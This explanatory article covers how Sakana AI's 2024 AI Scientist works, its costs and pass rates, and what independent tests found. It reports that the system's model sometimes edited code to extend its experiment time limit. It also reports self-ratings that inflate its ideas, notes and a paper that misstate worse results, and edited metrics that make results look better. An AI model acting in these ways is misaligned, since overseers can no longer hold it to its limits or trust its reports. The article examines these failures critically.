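# Sakana AI's 2024 AI Scientist: how it was built and what independent tests found

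## What the AI Scientist is and who built it

The AI Scientist is a program that uses language models to do machine-learning research. It proposes ideas, writes and runs the code that tests them, writes up the results as a conference-style paper and scores the paper. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released it in August 2024 with co-authors at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia (UBC). Several later systems have almost the same name, and the release date is the surest way to tell them apart.

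Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange, Jakob Foerster, Jeff Clune and David Ha posted *The AI Scientist* (2024) on 12 August 2024. Sakana AI's blog post, which NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) dates to 13 August, announced the system and the release of its code. Lange and Ha worked at Sakana AI. Foerster leads the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR), which the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* places in the Department of Engineering Science. Chris Lu belonged to both FLAIR and Sakana AI, and Clune and Cong Lu were at the University of British Columbia. Funding came from Canadian research bodies (the Vector Institute, the CIFAR AI Chairs program and the research council NSERC), Schmidt Futures, Open Philanthropy and a private donor, Rafael Cosman.

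The AI Scientist grew out of narrower work. According to Sakana AI's announcement, the company had used language models earlier in 2024 to invent new objective functions (the formulas a model is trained to optimize) for tuning other language models. That work automated one step of a researcher's job, and the AI Scientist was an attempt to automate every step.

### The parts and how they fit together

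The AI Scientist is an ordinary program that sends text to models trained by other companies and acts on their responses. On the day of the release, SiliconANGLE's *Sakana AI creates an ‘AI Scientist’ to automate scientific research and discovery* (2024) incorrectly introduced it as a generative AI model.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. By repeating this prediction, it can write paragraphs or working code. A model produces only text, but it becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out the actions specified in that text, such as searching the literature or changing a file, and feeds the results back as input. The AI Scientist also relies on self-reflection, which means asking a model to criticise and revise its previous answer. The published settings allow three rounds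 of self-reflection for each research idea and five for each review.

The AI Scientist edits files through Aider, an open-source coding assistant by Paul Gauthier. The model writes out the lines to find and their replacements, and Aider makes the edit. Aider also wrote a significant share of the AI Scientist's own code.

People still have to write a template for each research area, containing a small working experiment, plotting code, baseline results from the unmodified experiment, and a blank paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use. The user also adds one or two seed ideas as examples of the kind of proposal the system should produce. These were modest, typically a change to the learning rate (how large a step the network takes at each update) or the batch size (how many examples it sees before each update).

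The model then proposes about fifty further ideas, rates each for interest, feasibility and novelty, and searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for work that already covers it. Aider edits the experiment script to test the idea. An outer program, the runner script, launches up to five experiments, returns error messages so the code can be fixed, and stops any experiment that runs longer than 7,200 seconds. In some runs, the model tried to extend this limit by editing the code. Next, the model writes plotting code and notes on each figure, fills in the blank paper section by section, looks up papers to cite, and fixes errors that stop the file from compiling. Finally, the automated reviewer, a language-model program with a conference review form, scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

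### Three small research areas

The team wrote three templates, all of them small enough to run cheaply.

One template concerns diffusion models, the family behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to real examples and teaches the network to remove it, so that the trained network can generate new examples from pure noise. In this template, the models learn four distributions of points on a flat plane, including simple geometric shapes, a pair of interlocking crescents and a dinosaur. The code adapts tiny-diffusion, a public project by Tanel Pärnamaa. Along with the generated samples, the template reports an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of generated points differs from the real one (lower is better, and zero would be a perfect match). The team thought researchers had studied low-dimensional diffusion much less than image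 generation, so there might be something left to find.

The language template trains a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to predict text character by character. It adapts Andrej Karpathy's NanoGPT and uses the works of Shakespeare along with enwik8 and text8, two standard extracts from Wikipedia. The goal is to lower the network's error on text not used in training. The researchers expected less from this template because so many people had already tuned this task.

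The remaining template is about grokking, an odd training behavior that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A network first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, and then, much later, its accuracy on the new ones rises steeply. The template generates four small datasets, mostly of modular arithmetic (as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2). It trains a transformer on each dataset three times, from different random starting values, and counts the updates until the network answers every held-out example correctly. This setup suits open questions, such as which conditions cause grokking, better than a contest for the lowest error does.

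So people had chosen the subject, the data and the main metric before the system produced its first idea, and it could not download other datasets. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the successor, lists the hand-written template first among the limits on the 2024 system's autonomy, because every new topic needed a new template.

### The claims of August 2024

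The team ran each template with four language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, were available only through their makers' paid interfaces. DeepSeek Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them. A run of about fifty ideas took about twelve hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The twelve runs together produced 290 complete papers.

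Sakana AI's broadest claim was that the AI Scientist was the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery. Computers had contributed to discovery for decades, so the claim depends on the word "comprehensive". FunSearch, which found new mathematics by having a language model write and improve programs, and GNoME, which predicted new materials, each worked in a restricted domain and wrote no papers. The AI Scientist was much less impressive than either as a source of discoveries, but it combined steps that those systems left to people.

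The most widely repeated claim about the AI Scientist was its price, about $15 a paper. Dividing the total costs in *The AI Scientist* by the number of complete papers gives a lower average, about $7 across all twelve runs, but the cost varied widely by model: about $9 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, $20 with GPT-4o, $5 with Llama 3.1 405B and 33 cents with DeepSeek Coder. The combined average for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o is about $13, close to the advertised price. GPT-4o's papers were expensive largely because it had trouble with LaTeX, which left many of them unfinished. The cheap papers from the two open-weight models often lacked sections or results. Most of the money went on model fees for coding and writing. The costs don't include the hours that people spent preparing the templates.

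The team's other two claims were that its automated reviewer performed at a near-human level when compared with real conference decisions from 2022, and that some of the generated papers passed the acceptance threshold of a top machine-learning conference. The second claim is only as reliable as the first, because the same automated reviewer scored the generated papers. It used the scale of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, where 6 means "Weak Accept" and is about what the average accepted paper gets from human reviewers. Only one of the twelve runs produced a paper that scored 6, and none produced a higher score. Sakana AI did not submit any of the 2024 papers for human peer review.

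The paper's limitations section is also more cautious in its claims than the abstract. It advises readers not to take the generated science at face value and to treat the generated papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

### The archive

The full title of the 2024 paper refers to "open-ended" discovery, a term with a technical meaning. Open-endedness researchers look for algorithms that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. On the *Research* page of his website, Clune gives natural evolution and human culture as the models to follow.

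The argument for working this way is that the steps leading to a good result often don't resemble it. Lila's *What's a science startup doing with an open-endedness team* recounts a standard example from Kenneth Stanley, one of the field's founders. Stanley was using Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, and picked an image that looked like an alien face. Several generations later, its descendants looked like a racecar. Someone trying to breed a racecar by keeping only the pictures most like one would have discarded the face. Algorithms in this tradition therefore keep a varied archive of what they have found and make new things by altering old ones.

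The AI Scientist's archive is a growing list of research ideas. Each time the program prompts the language model for another idea, it includes the earlier ones and requires the model to explain how its proposal differs. The model plays the role that random mutation plays in evolution. In the full design, finished papers and their review scores would also enter the archive, so that each result could lead to the next question, much as it does among human scientists.

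The published runs left out that last part. To save time and money, the team generated all the ideas before any paper was written or scored, so the archive held proposals but no findings. The team reported that this did not lower the average review score. That supports the shortcut, but the 2024 paper has no evidence of discoveries building on one another. Either feedback from finished work added little, or the automated reviewer was not sensitive enough to detect what it added. In 2026, in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, Clune still described building on earlier discoveries as a subject for further research.

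### The later versions

Three publications followed. In April 2025 Yamada and colleagues presented a version that needs no template because it writes its own starting code. It explores many variants of an experiment in parallel, as branches of a tree, whereas the 2024 system made one change after another. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it by prior agreement. In March 2026 *Nature* published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers both the template-based and the template-free designs. It calls both "The AI Scientist", so a result from that article may belong to either, though the workshop paper belongs to the template-free one. In October 2026 Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, all at Sakana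 AI, published *The Agentic Scientist*, which describes a system that directs newer coding agents, checks their work against written criteria and can take guidance from a human researcher. Its code repository is named AI-Scientist-v3, and ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper written with the help of a development version. The underlying models changed as much as the designs did, and Lu, Lu and colleagues found that the papers' scores, again from an automated reviewer, rose steadily with the release date of the model used. The 2024 system's flaws are those of a program built on mid-2024 models and do not show what AI can do in late 2026.

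## Generating ideas and checking whether they are new

The AI Scientist generates research ideas by sending the language model nearly the same prompt about fifty times. A standing instruction tells the model to act as an ambitious PhD student who hopes to publish a significant paper. Each prompt contains the template's task description, the full experiment script and every idea already in the archive, followed by a request for the next idea. The idea must be testable with the code in the prompt, without any other data or resources, and should matter beyond the template's dataset and network.

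The prompt includes no papers or search results, so the model generates ideas from what it learned about the literature in training. The system checks published work only afterwards, to decide whether to reject an idea.

In each response, the model first explains why the idea is worth trying, how the experiment would go, what the ideal outcome would be and how the idea differs from the earlier ones. It then fills in six fields in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The fields are a short name, a title for the eventual paper, an outline of the experiment (down to which functions in the code need changing), and ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Its instructions are to be "cautious and realistic" when rating its own ideas. It can stop before using all three rounds of self-reflection.

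### The ideas from one grokking run

An appendix to *The AI Scientist* lists every idea from one run, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 worked on the grokking template. The first is the seed idea, which is to start training with small batches and gradually increase the batch size, in the hope that the network generalizes sooner. Its ratings are 6 for interestingness, 4 for feasibility and 4 for novelty.

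The model's first idea of its own was to vary the network's size from one layer to eight and record when grokking occurs. It rated this idea 8, 7 and 7. It then proposed comparing two optimizers (the rules that turn the network's error into changes to its weights), each with two learning-rate schedules, and rated that 9, 8 and 8. Its next ideas were to bias the training data, but not the test data, towards small numbers (8, 8 and 8), and then to add noise to the inputs (9, 8 and 9).

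These are sensible student projects, each testing how a change to one part of the experiment affects grokking. Most of the later ideas either change another part, such as the initial weights or the activation function, or add a new measurement and plot it next to the grokking curve. A few are more ambitious. One relates grokking to minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest description of it. The team considered this connection particularly interesting.

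The ratings are close to useless for choosing among the ideas. The model gave 48 of its 50 ideas a 9 for interestingness and 49 an 8 or 9 for novelty. No idea got less than 6 for feasibility. The model rated one proposal 9 for feasibility even though it required 600 training runs, compared with twelve for the template's baseline. The proposal was to train networks from fifty random starting points at three learning rates on each of four datasets, to find out what makes a starting point "lucky". Only 25 of the ideas in this run led to completed experiments. The team acknowledged that language models tend to overestimate how interesting, feasible and novel an idea is.

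### Repeated ideas and missing results

The model repeated itself even though its prompt included every earlier idea. Its twentieth idea was to look for "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can learn a task on their own if training restarts from their original weights. Its forty-seventh had the same name and was essentially the same study, with an added comparison to a simpler network. Two proposals to track mutual information (how much knowing one quantity helps predict another) also shared a name, and differed mainly in the estimation method and the layers examined. The model also twice proposed looking for critical periods in training by briefly raising the learning rate at different points, tenfold in one version and fivefold in the other.

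The team also reported that different runs, and even different models, produced very similar ideas. For example, two of the four diffusion papers they highlighted, one on dual-scale denoising and the other on a pair of "expert" networks, both split the denoising network into two parallel branches. The team viewed this pair favorably and called the second paper a radically different take on a similar idea. To reduce repetition in general, they suggested letting the system explore its best ideas in more depth and giving it material from recently published papers.

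The full loop that Sakana AI described should have fed the results of finished papers back into idea generation. The published runs left out this feedback, so when the model proposed the critical-periods study again, it had no information about whether the earlier version had found anything.

The team said this shortcut did not lower the average review score but gave no figures. The average is also a poor test, because the point of feedback is to find and pursue a few promising lines of work, which could improve the best papers a lot while barely changing the average.

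It is also unclear how much the model would have learned from the full loop. In the description of this stage, the only feedback on finished ideas is numerical review scores. A low score could mean that the idea failed, the code had a bug or the paper was badly written. A human researcher would want to see the actual results before choosing a follow-up.

### The novelty check

Once the list is complete, the program prompts the same model to judge whether each idea is new. It again gives the model the role of an ambitious PhD student, but now instructs it to be a harsh critic and to require that each idea contribute enough for a new conference or workshop paper.

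The model has up to ten rounds to check whether an idea is new. In each round, it writes its reasoning and a search query. The program sends the query to Semantic Scholar and returns the top ten results with their abstracts, which the model reads in the next round. The first round begins without any results, so the model can see at most nine sets, or ninety abstracts. It never sees the full text of a paper. It can stop at any point by writing a fixed phrase that declares the idea novel or not novel.

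The instructions define an idea as novel if the model has not found a significantly overlapping paper "after sufficient searching", but they do not specify how much searching is sufficient. A search that finds no such paper therefore counts in the idea's favor, even if the queries were bad.

In the grokking run, the check rejected four ideas. Two were the lottery-ticket studies. The third treated grokking as a phase transition, like water freezing, and the fourth connected it to double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. The model had rated all four at 8 or 9 for novelty when it proposed them, while the seed idea, rated 4, passed. So the search added information that the ratings lacked. But it compares each idea with published papers, not with the rest of the archive, and it passed both mutual-information proposals and both critical-periods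 proposals.

The instructions also advise that a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact name or its authors. This helps with famous papers, which probably appeared many times in the training data. It doesn't help much with obscure papers or those that came out after the training data ended, which are the cases where a literature search matters most.

When the model can't supply a paper's title, its search depends on the right keywords. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* that a keyword search can easily miss an important paper that doesn't contain the exact keyword. This is a serious weakness in machine learning, where the same technique often has several names.

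Two proposals on the grokking list, one about "simplicity bias" and the other about "effective dimension", would both compute the singular values of the network's weight matrices every 500 updates and plot the result against the grokking curve. Singular values show roughly how many independent directions each matrix uses. If someone had already published this as a study of simplicity bias, a search for "effective dimension" could return ten papers on other subjects. The model would correctly find no overlap with any of them and label the idea novel. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* that the check did label well-known methods as novel.

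Shahid and colleagues built an alternative that searches with the full text of the idea as well as with keywords. It then ranks the results by how closely they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and area of application. This method depends less on exact wording, but it still misses any relevant paper that the initial search doesn't return.

### How many ideas passed

Across the twelve runs, the check labelled 515 of 616 ideas (84%) as novel. The totals include the one or two seed ideas in each run.

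| Model | Diffusion (of 51) | Language (of 52) | Grokking (of 51) | All (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 49 | 50 | 47 | 146 (95%) |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 44 | 51 | 136 (88%) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 42 | 37 | 46 | 125 (81%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 | 41 | 36 | 108 (70%) |

Each model judged only its own ideas, so a high pass rate could come from original ideas, a lenient judge or poor search queries. The pass rates therefore don't show that Claude had the most original ideas and Llama the least. GPT-4o passed every one of its grokking ideas, while Llama rejected fifteen of its own on the same template. GPT-4o's ideas may all have been new, but it may just as well have been less critical, or worse at finding earlier papers that contained them. The team warned that self-assessment makes such comparisons difficult. It did not report using a single judge for all four models' ideas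 or having human experts check a sample, either of which would have helped to separate the explanations.

In *The AI Scientist: How done it*, a walkthrough on the site of the software company Weights & Biases, an outside user tried the system on a model of how infectious diseases spread. No idea met the criteria with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, but one did after a switch to a newer version of GPT-4o. The switch changed both the model that proposed the ideas and the model that judged them, so here too it's impossible to tell which change made the difference.

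The repeated ideas also inflate the total, since two versions of one study count twice if both pass. A novelty label doesn't show whether an idea is good. Lu and colleagues describe the same kind of archive and Semantic Scholar filter in their 2026 article, but still list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures.

### Testing the check on known cases

Novelty is hard to check partly because people disagree about it too. Before building their system, Shahid and colleagues had two experts sort 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel. The experts' agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.68 on a second set of ideas, when the experts had just two categories and had to judge from the supplied papers alone. In the first exercise, they had sometimes relied on their general knowledge of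 the field because the most relevant papers from the search often didn't give them enough information to decide, and a model that reads only abstracts has the same problem.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, avoided some of this by testing novelty checks on cases where they had independent grounds for the right answer. They took 95 recent conference papers and had a language model rewrite each as a research proposal that looked new. It did this in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring around a different theoretical starting point. None of the resulting 380 proposals was really new. They then ran the 2024 system's check on each proposal, with the original paper included in a small pool of earlier work.

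The check rejected all 380 proposals, but not always for the right reason. It named the original paper in 292 cases. When the researchers removed the original from the pool, leaving no paper that anticipated the proposal, the check still rejected 91.

The novelty check did much worse on ideas that deserved to pass. Liu and colleagues generated proposals from papers published in 2025 and kept 400 that contained at least one contribution that researchers later published and that none of the closest earlier papers had established. The check rejected 52% of them. It also rejected 53% of a set of proposals based on papers accepted by a leading conference. For each of those papers, a reviewer had complained that one contribution was already known. Most good research builds on established work, so a check that accepts or rejects a whole proposal tends to reject new contributions along with known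 ones.

The audit's rejection rates can't be applied to the 2024 system, although they look like the opposite of the 2024 result, when the check passed five of every six ideas. The audit's judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model than any in the original runs, and a fixed pool of between twenty and a few hundred papers replaced the open search of Semantic Scholar. The same model also wrote the proposals and judged them, which may have biased the results. The audit did not test keyword search at all.

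When the right paper was in the pool, a strong model following the original instructions caught every disguised copy, but it also rejected many ideas that had something new in them. If the 2024 runs passed too many ideas, the main reason is probably that the searches missed the relevant papers or the models of the time failed to recognize them, not that the instructions were too lenient.

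## Running the experiments

Each idea that passes the novelty check goes to Aider, which has to turn a paragraph of description into working code. The opening prompt contains the idea, the baseline results and a limit of five runs. It also includes instructions to start by listing the planned runs, such as one for each value of a setting, and a note that the baseline doesn't need to be rerun.

The model then edits the experiment script for the first run on its list, and the runner script executes it. The command is always the same apart from the run's number, and the prompt forbids adding options, so the model has to edit the script for every variation, such as a new learning rate. The system keeps copies of the files from each execution so that people can later match the results to the code.

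If the experiment crashes or takes too long, the runner script returns the error to Aider, which edits the code and tries again, up to four attempts in all. After a successful run, the model receives the results as text, records them in a notes file in the style of a lab notebook, and revises its plan before the next edit. Once the runs are over, it edits the plotting script and adds a description of each figure to the notes. Aider has access to the history of its work at every step.

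In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
message = idea + baseline results + "plan up to 5 runs"

for i = 1 to 5:
    for attempt = 1 to 4:
        Aider edits experiment.py in response to message
        if the model has no more runs to do: go to plotting
        run "python experiment.py --out_dir=run_i" (limit 7,200 s)
        if it ended without an error: leave the inner loop
        message = the error, or a notice that time ran out
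    if all 4 attempts failed: abandon the idea
    message = results of run i + "take notes, replan, edit again"

plotting:
    Aider edits plot.py
    run "python plot.py" (limit 600 s), returning any errors
    Aider describes each figure in notes.txt
```

### What the model could edit

During this stage the model worked on the experiment script, the plotting script and the notes. The runner script was part of the outer program. In the released code, it contains the fixed command, the number of attempts and the time limits, and Aider can't edit it.

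The experiment script loads the data, trains the network, and calculates and saves the scores. The model could therefore change how the results were measured as well as the experiment itself. The runner script cannot calculate scores independently and only checks whether the experiment script finished in time and without an error.

The time limits were generous for experiments this small. Five experiments that each ran for the full 7,200 seconds would take ten hours, but the twelve-hour runs on eight H100 chips used only about two chip-hours per idea. The experiments left much of each chip's capacity idle, and the team expected cheaper chips to take about as long.

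### How many ideas finished

Across the twelve runs, 317 of 616 ideas (51%) got through their experiments.

| Model | Diffusion (of 51) | Language (of 52) | Grokking (of 51) | All (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 38 | 20 | 25 | 83 (54%) |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 30 | 22 | 69 (45%) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 32 | 23 | 38 | 93 (60%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 | 21 | 30 | 72 (47%) |
| All four models | 108 of 204 | 94 of 208 | 115 of 204 | 317 of 616 |

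These percentages understate Aider's success, because the novelty check had already rejected 101 of the ideas. Of the 515 that passed, 62% finished, a respectable rate for mid-2024. With the best models of the time, Aider solved 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test drawn from real issues in public software projects, although those projects are much larger than a template. The team had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, but the repair loop fixed the resulting error in the runs that went on to produce papers.

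The ranking of the models is harder to interpret. Of the ideas that passed the novelty check, DeepSeek Coder finished 74%, Llama 67%, Claude 57% and GPT-4o 51%. The two open-weight models finished the largest shares, although the team thought Claude wrote the best papers and GPT-4o the second best. One reason may be that the models were implementing different ideas. *The AI Scientist* describes many of the system's promising ideas as too hard for it to implement, and a model that proposes small changes will finish more of its ideas.

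DeepSeek Coder's lead is especially odd because the team found that it often failed to call Aider's tools correctly. A failed edit could raise the completion count. The template's script already works, so if Aider doesn't apply a change, the old code runs without error. The team did not report whether this happened, or how many ideas failed because of crashes, timeouts or faulty edits. Beel, Kan and Baumgart also found coding failures in their independent test.

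### One set of notes

In August 2024 Oshima, of the Japanese company Jizai, ran the language template with GPT-4o and published the notes from one idea in *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*. The idea, one of the template's seed ideas, was to start training with a small block size (the number of characters the network sees at once) and increase it later, in the hope of learning faster. Oshima watched Aider fix a series of ordinary bugs, such as missing arguments and arrays of the wrong shape, before the experiments ran.

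The notes record a baseline and four runs. These are the results on enwik8, one of the Wikipedia extracts, where a lower error is better:

| Run | Block size | Error on held-out text | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 256 | 1.00 | 3,731 |
| 1 | 128, then 256 | 1.08 | 1,934 |
| 2 | 64, then 256 | 1.20 | 1,191 |
| 3 | 32, then 256 | 1.34 | 784 |
| 4 | 16, then 256 | 1.52 | 618 |

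The first run was already worse than the baseline, and each further cut in the starting size made the error larger. The model is prompted to replan after every result so that it can react to this kind of evidence, but GPT-4o kept halving the starting size. It noted on every run that training had become faster but the error "did not improve", although the error had risen by 50%.

The training times also don't fit the notes. According to the notes, the block size went up to 256 halfway through training. The second half should then have taken about half as long as the whole baseline run, or roughly 1,865 seconds, but runs 2, 3 and 4 each took less than that in total. A faster machine doesn't explain this, because the trained networks generated text at nearly the same speed in all five runs. Most likely, the switch to 256 never took effect and the network trained on short blocks throughout, which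 would also explain why the error rose so much.

If so, the experiment did not test the idea. But the script ran to the end and saved plausible numbers, so the loop had nothing to repair. Oshima reports that the finished paper presented the result as faster training without a loss of accuracy.

The descriptions of the figures would not have helped a reader notice the problem. The model couldn't see images, so it had to describe its plots from the code and the numbers. For each plot, the notes cover what the axes show and why such a plot is useful, but not the shape of the curves.

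The time limit also affected which experiments could finish on Oshima's machine, which had a weak graphics chip. The language template trains on Shakespeare three times and on each Wikipedia extract once, and the unmodified baseline took about 8,900 seconds to do this. This idea finished because it trained faster than the baseline, but one that left the training speed unchanged would have timed out. Oshima advised readers with the same problem to raise the limit to 21,600 seconds.

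### Errors that leave no error message

The 2024 team found several mistakes of this kind in its own results. Some of the language-modelling ideas scored well because they let the network see the text it was supposed to predict. The template measures the average of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over all positions t, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct character after seeing only the earlier ones. Oshima's baseline scored 1.47 on Shakespeare. This corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the average) of about 4.3, so the network was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely characters.

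Suppose a modification computes an average over the whole passage and feeds it back in at every position. The input at each position now contains information about the character there and every character after it. The error falls, although the network has not become any better at prediction. Testing on held-out text doesn't expose the leak, because the same code leaks later characters there too. Generating new text would be a better test, since there are no later characters to leak, but the template's score doesn't depend on the quality of generated text.

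A small leak is more dangerous than a large one. If perplexity fell to nearly 1, anyone familiar with the field would suspect a bug, but a drop of a few percent looks like a successful result.

Other results came from unfair comparisons. A network that is larger or trains for longer often does better regardless of the idea being tested. To show that the idea helped, a researcher would compare the new network with a baseline that has the same size or uses the same amount of computation. The system often didn't do this, which the team blamed on the limited number of experiments. The opening prompt probably also contributed, because it discourages the model from rerunning the baseline, and a fair comparison would often need a new baseline run.

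StyleFusion, one of the ten papers that the team highlighted, adds a component to each layer of a transformer that is supposed to adapt the network to different writing styles. The results were strong, but the team suspected that the extra parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) might account for them. The style labels given to the network also appeared to be assigned at random at every update. If so, the network could not have learned anything about style from them, which makes the paper's explanation of its results very unlikely.

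The model also sometimes changed the loss function, the formula for the network's error, and then compared the new number with the old baseline. This could easily happen with one idea from Oshima's run. GPT-4o proposed hiding 15% of the characters, training the network to fill them in, and adding the error on that task to the usual error with a weight of 0.5. If the edited script saved the combined error under the old name, "validation loss", the model could still subtract one number from the other, but the result would no longer be comparable with the baseline's 1.47.

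A metric can also fail to measure what its name suggests. In the paper that linked grokking to minimum description length, the model estimated description length by counting the parameters above a threshold. The count correlated with grokking, but the paper did little to show that it was a good estimate of description length.

Another highlighted paper used Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, to adjust the learning rate during training. The team doubted that such a simple version of the method suited the problem, though it happened to work. The paper also used the fall in error on the held-out text as both the reward and the measure of success, so that text was no longer fully held out. A supervisor would correct this mistake, but its effect was probably small because the method could adjust only the learning rate.

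All of these scripts would end normally and save their results in the expected place. Catching the errors would require comparing the code with the idea, or the measurement with its intended meaning, and the 2024 loop did neither. Only the model that had written the code evaluated the results. A surprisingly good score gave less reason to investigate than a crash, because a good score was the goal. The repair loop may also introduce errors, since deleting the code that implements the idea can stop a crash just as fixing it can.

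The team recommended checking the code by hand before trusting any result, and suggested having a second model look for mistakes in it. A fixed scoring program that the model couldn't edit would catch many changed metrics. It would be harder to use with ideas that change the network's inputs and outputs or need a new measurement, as many of the grokking ideas did.

### Tree search in the 2025 version

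In the 2024 system, each run started from the code of the last one, so a bad early decision could affect everything after it. The 2025 version explores a tree in which each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. The program can go back to any earlier node and develop it in a different direction.

Lu and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2026 article. At each step, the program picks several nodes and works on them in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a node that has failed and tries to debug it. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses the most promising working node to improve, based on factors such as scores, the course of training and plot quality. Each experiment may run for up to an hour.

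The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and running ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see how much it matters. At the end of each stage, a language model selects the best node as the starting point for the next. codepointer's *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* shows that the outer program hard-codes the stages, so the model doesn't decide their order.

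*Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* by lovkush points out that the new version's idea-generation stage still takes some human-written code as input, which qualifies the claim that this version needs no human-written template. That code is generic enough to serve many research questions, whereas a 2024 template was a complete experiment on one subject.

Several of the additions could catch errors that the 2024 loop missed. Another model, OpenAI's o3, criticizes the code after it runs. A model that can read images inspects the plots, and the program marks the node as faulty if a plot is misleading or unclear, even if the code ran perfectly. The program can also repeat an experiment with different random starting values to see how much the result varies. The 2024 language template trained only once on each Wikipedia extract, so its results could not show whether a small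 improvement there was due to chance.

But searching over many versions creates a new risk. If only one branch leaks future text, it will have the best score, and a search guided partly by scores will tend to keep it. The more versions the program tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of an error. The critic has to catch the error before the search builds on that version.

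Lu and colleagues tested whether more search led to better papers. They varied the number of search nodes up to about thirty and scored thirty papers at each of four budgets. Average scores from the automated reviewer rose with the budget, but by less than about one point in total on a ten-point scale. Even at the largest budget, the average was near 4, well short of a "Weak Accept". The reviewer reads the finished paper and not the code, so a higher score could reflect sounder experiments or just more of them. The article still lists incorrect implementations and a lack of methodological rigor among the common failures.

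## Writing the paper, with one example followed through

After the experiments, Aider turns the notes and figures into a paper. The 2024 team included this step because people can learn more easily from a paper than from a folder of code and logs, and because an existing conference's review form provides a standard way to judge a paper.

Aider fills in the blank LaTeX paper in a fixed order: title and abstract, introduction, background, method, experimental setup, results and conclusion. Each prompt includes short advice on the section, adapted from a popular guide called "How to ML Paper", and the model is told to use only real results from the notes and figures. Its input includes the sections it has already written, and it revises each new one once before starting the next.

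At this stage, Aider only sketches the related-work section, which should compare the paper with other attempts at the same problem. It writes the sketch in LaTeX comments, which don't appear in the finished document. The citations come from a separate search of up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model reads the draft, picks the most important missing citation and searches Semantic Scholar for it, as in the novelty check. The model then chooses which results to cite, if any, and describes where and how to cite them. The program copies the bibliography entries from Semantic Scholar, and Aider works the citations into the text.

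Because the program copies the entries, this search can't add citations to nonexistent papers, which are common in text from language models. The model may still describe a real paper wrongly, since it has read only the abstract. It may also fail to credit work that an idea resembles. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) report that experts found substantial uncredited borrowing in three of the ten generated papers that the team highlighted.

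The first drafts were often wordy and repetitive, so the model goes through the paper again, section by section, to cut repetition. The program then looks for missing figures and duplicate headings, and Aider gets up to five rounds to fix LaTeX errors. According to the 2024 paper, the compiler's errors go back to Aider, but in the released code Aider gets its messages from a separate tool that searches the LaTeX file for likely mistakes. The compiler runs only after the last repair, so Aider cannot fix errors that the compiler finds.

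The model couldn't see images, so it couldn't tell when a plot was unreadable or a table ran off the page, and both happened. It also sometimes referred to image files that didn't exist. In the 2025 version, a model that can read images compares each figure with its caption during the write-up, but Lu and colleagues still list duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

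### How many papers, and at what cost

Of the 317 ideas that got through their experiments, 290 became complete papers, which means only that the file compiled into a valid document.

| Model | Experiments finished | Complete papers | Total cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 83 | 83 | $750 | $9.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 45 | $900 | $20.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 93 | 90 | $30 | $0.33 |
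| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 72 | $360 | $5.00 |
| All four models | 317 | 290 | $2,040 | $7.03 |

GPT-4o accounts for 24 of the 27 papers lost at this stage, largely because it had trouble with LaTeX. It lost one of 17 papers on the diffusion template, nine of 22 on grokking and 14 of 30 on language modelling. The name of the language template's Shakespeare dataset, shakespeare_char, may have contributed, because LaTeX treats a bare underscore in ordinary text as an error. The released prompts include a warning about this name.

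The costs per paper are approximate because the team rounded the cost of each run and gave the same figure for all three of a model's runs. They include money spent on ideas that never became papers, so they depend heavily on how many ideas fail. Claude's diffusion and language runs each cost about $250, but the diffusion run produced 38 papers at $6.60 each and the language run produced 20 at $12.50 each. If GPT-4o had turned all 69 of its finished experiments into papers, its average cost would have been about $13 instead of $20.

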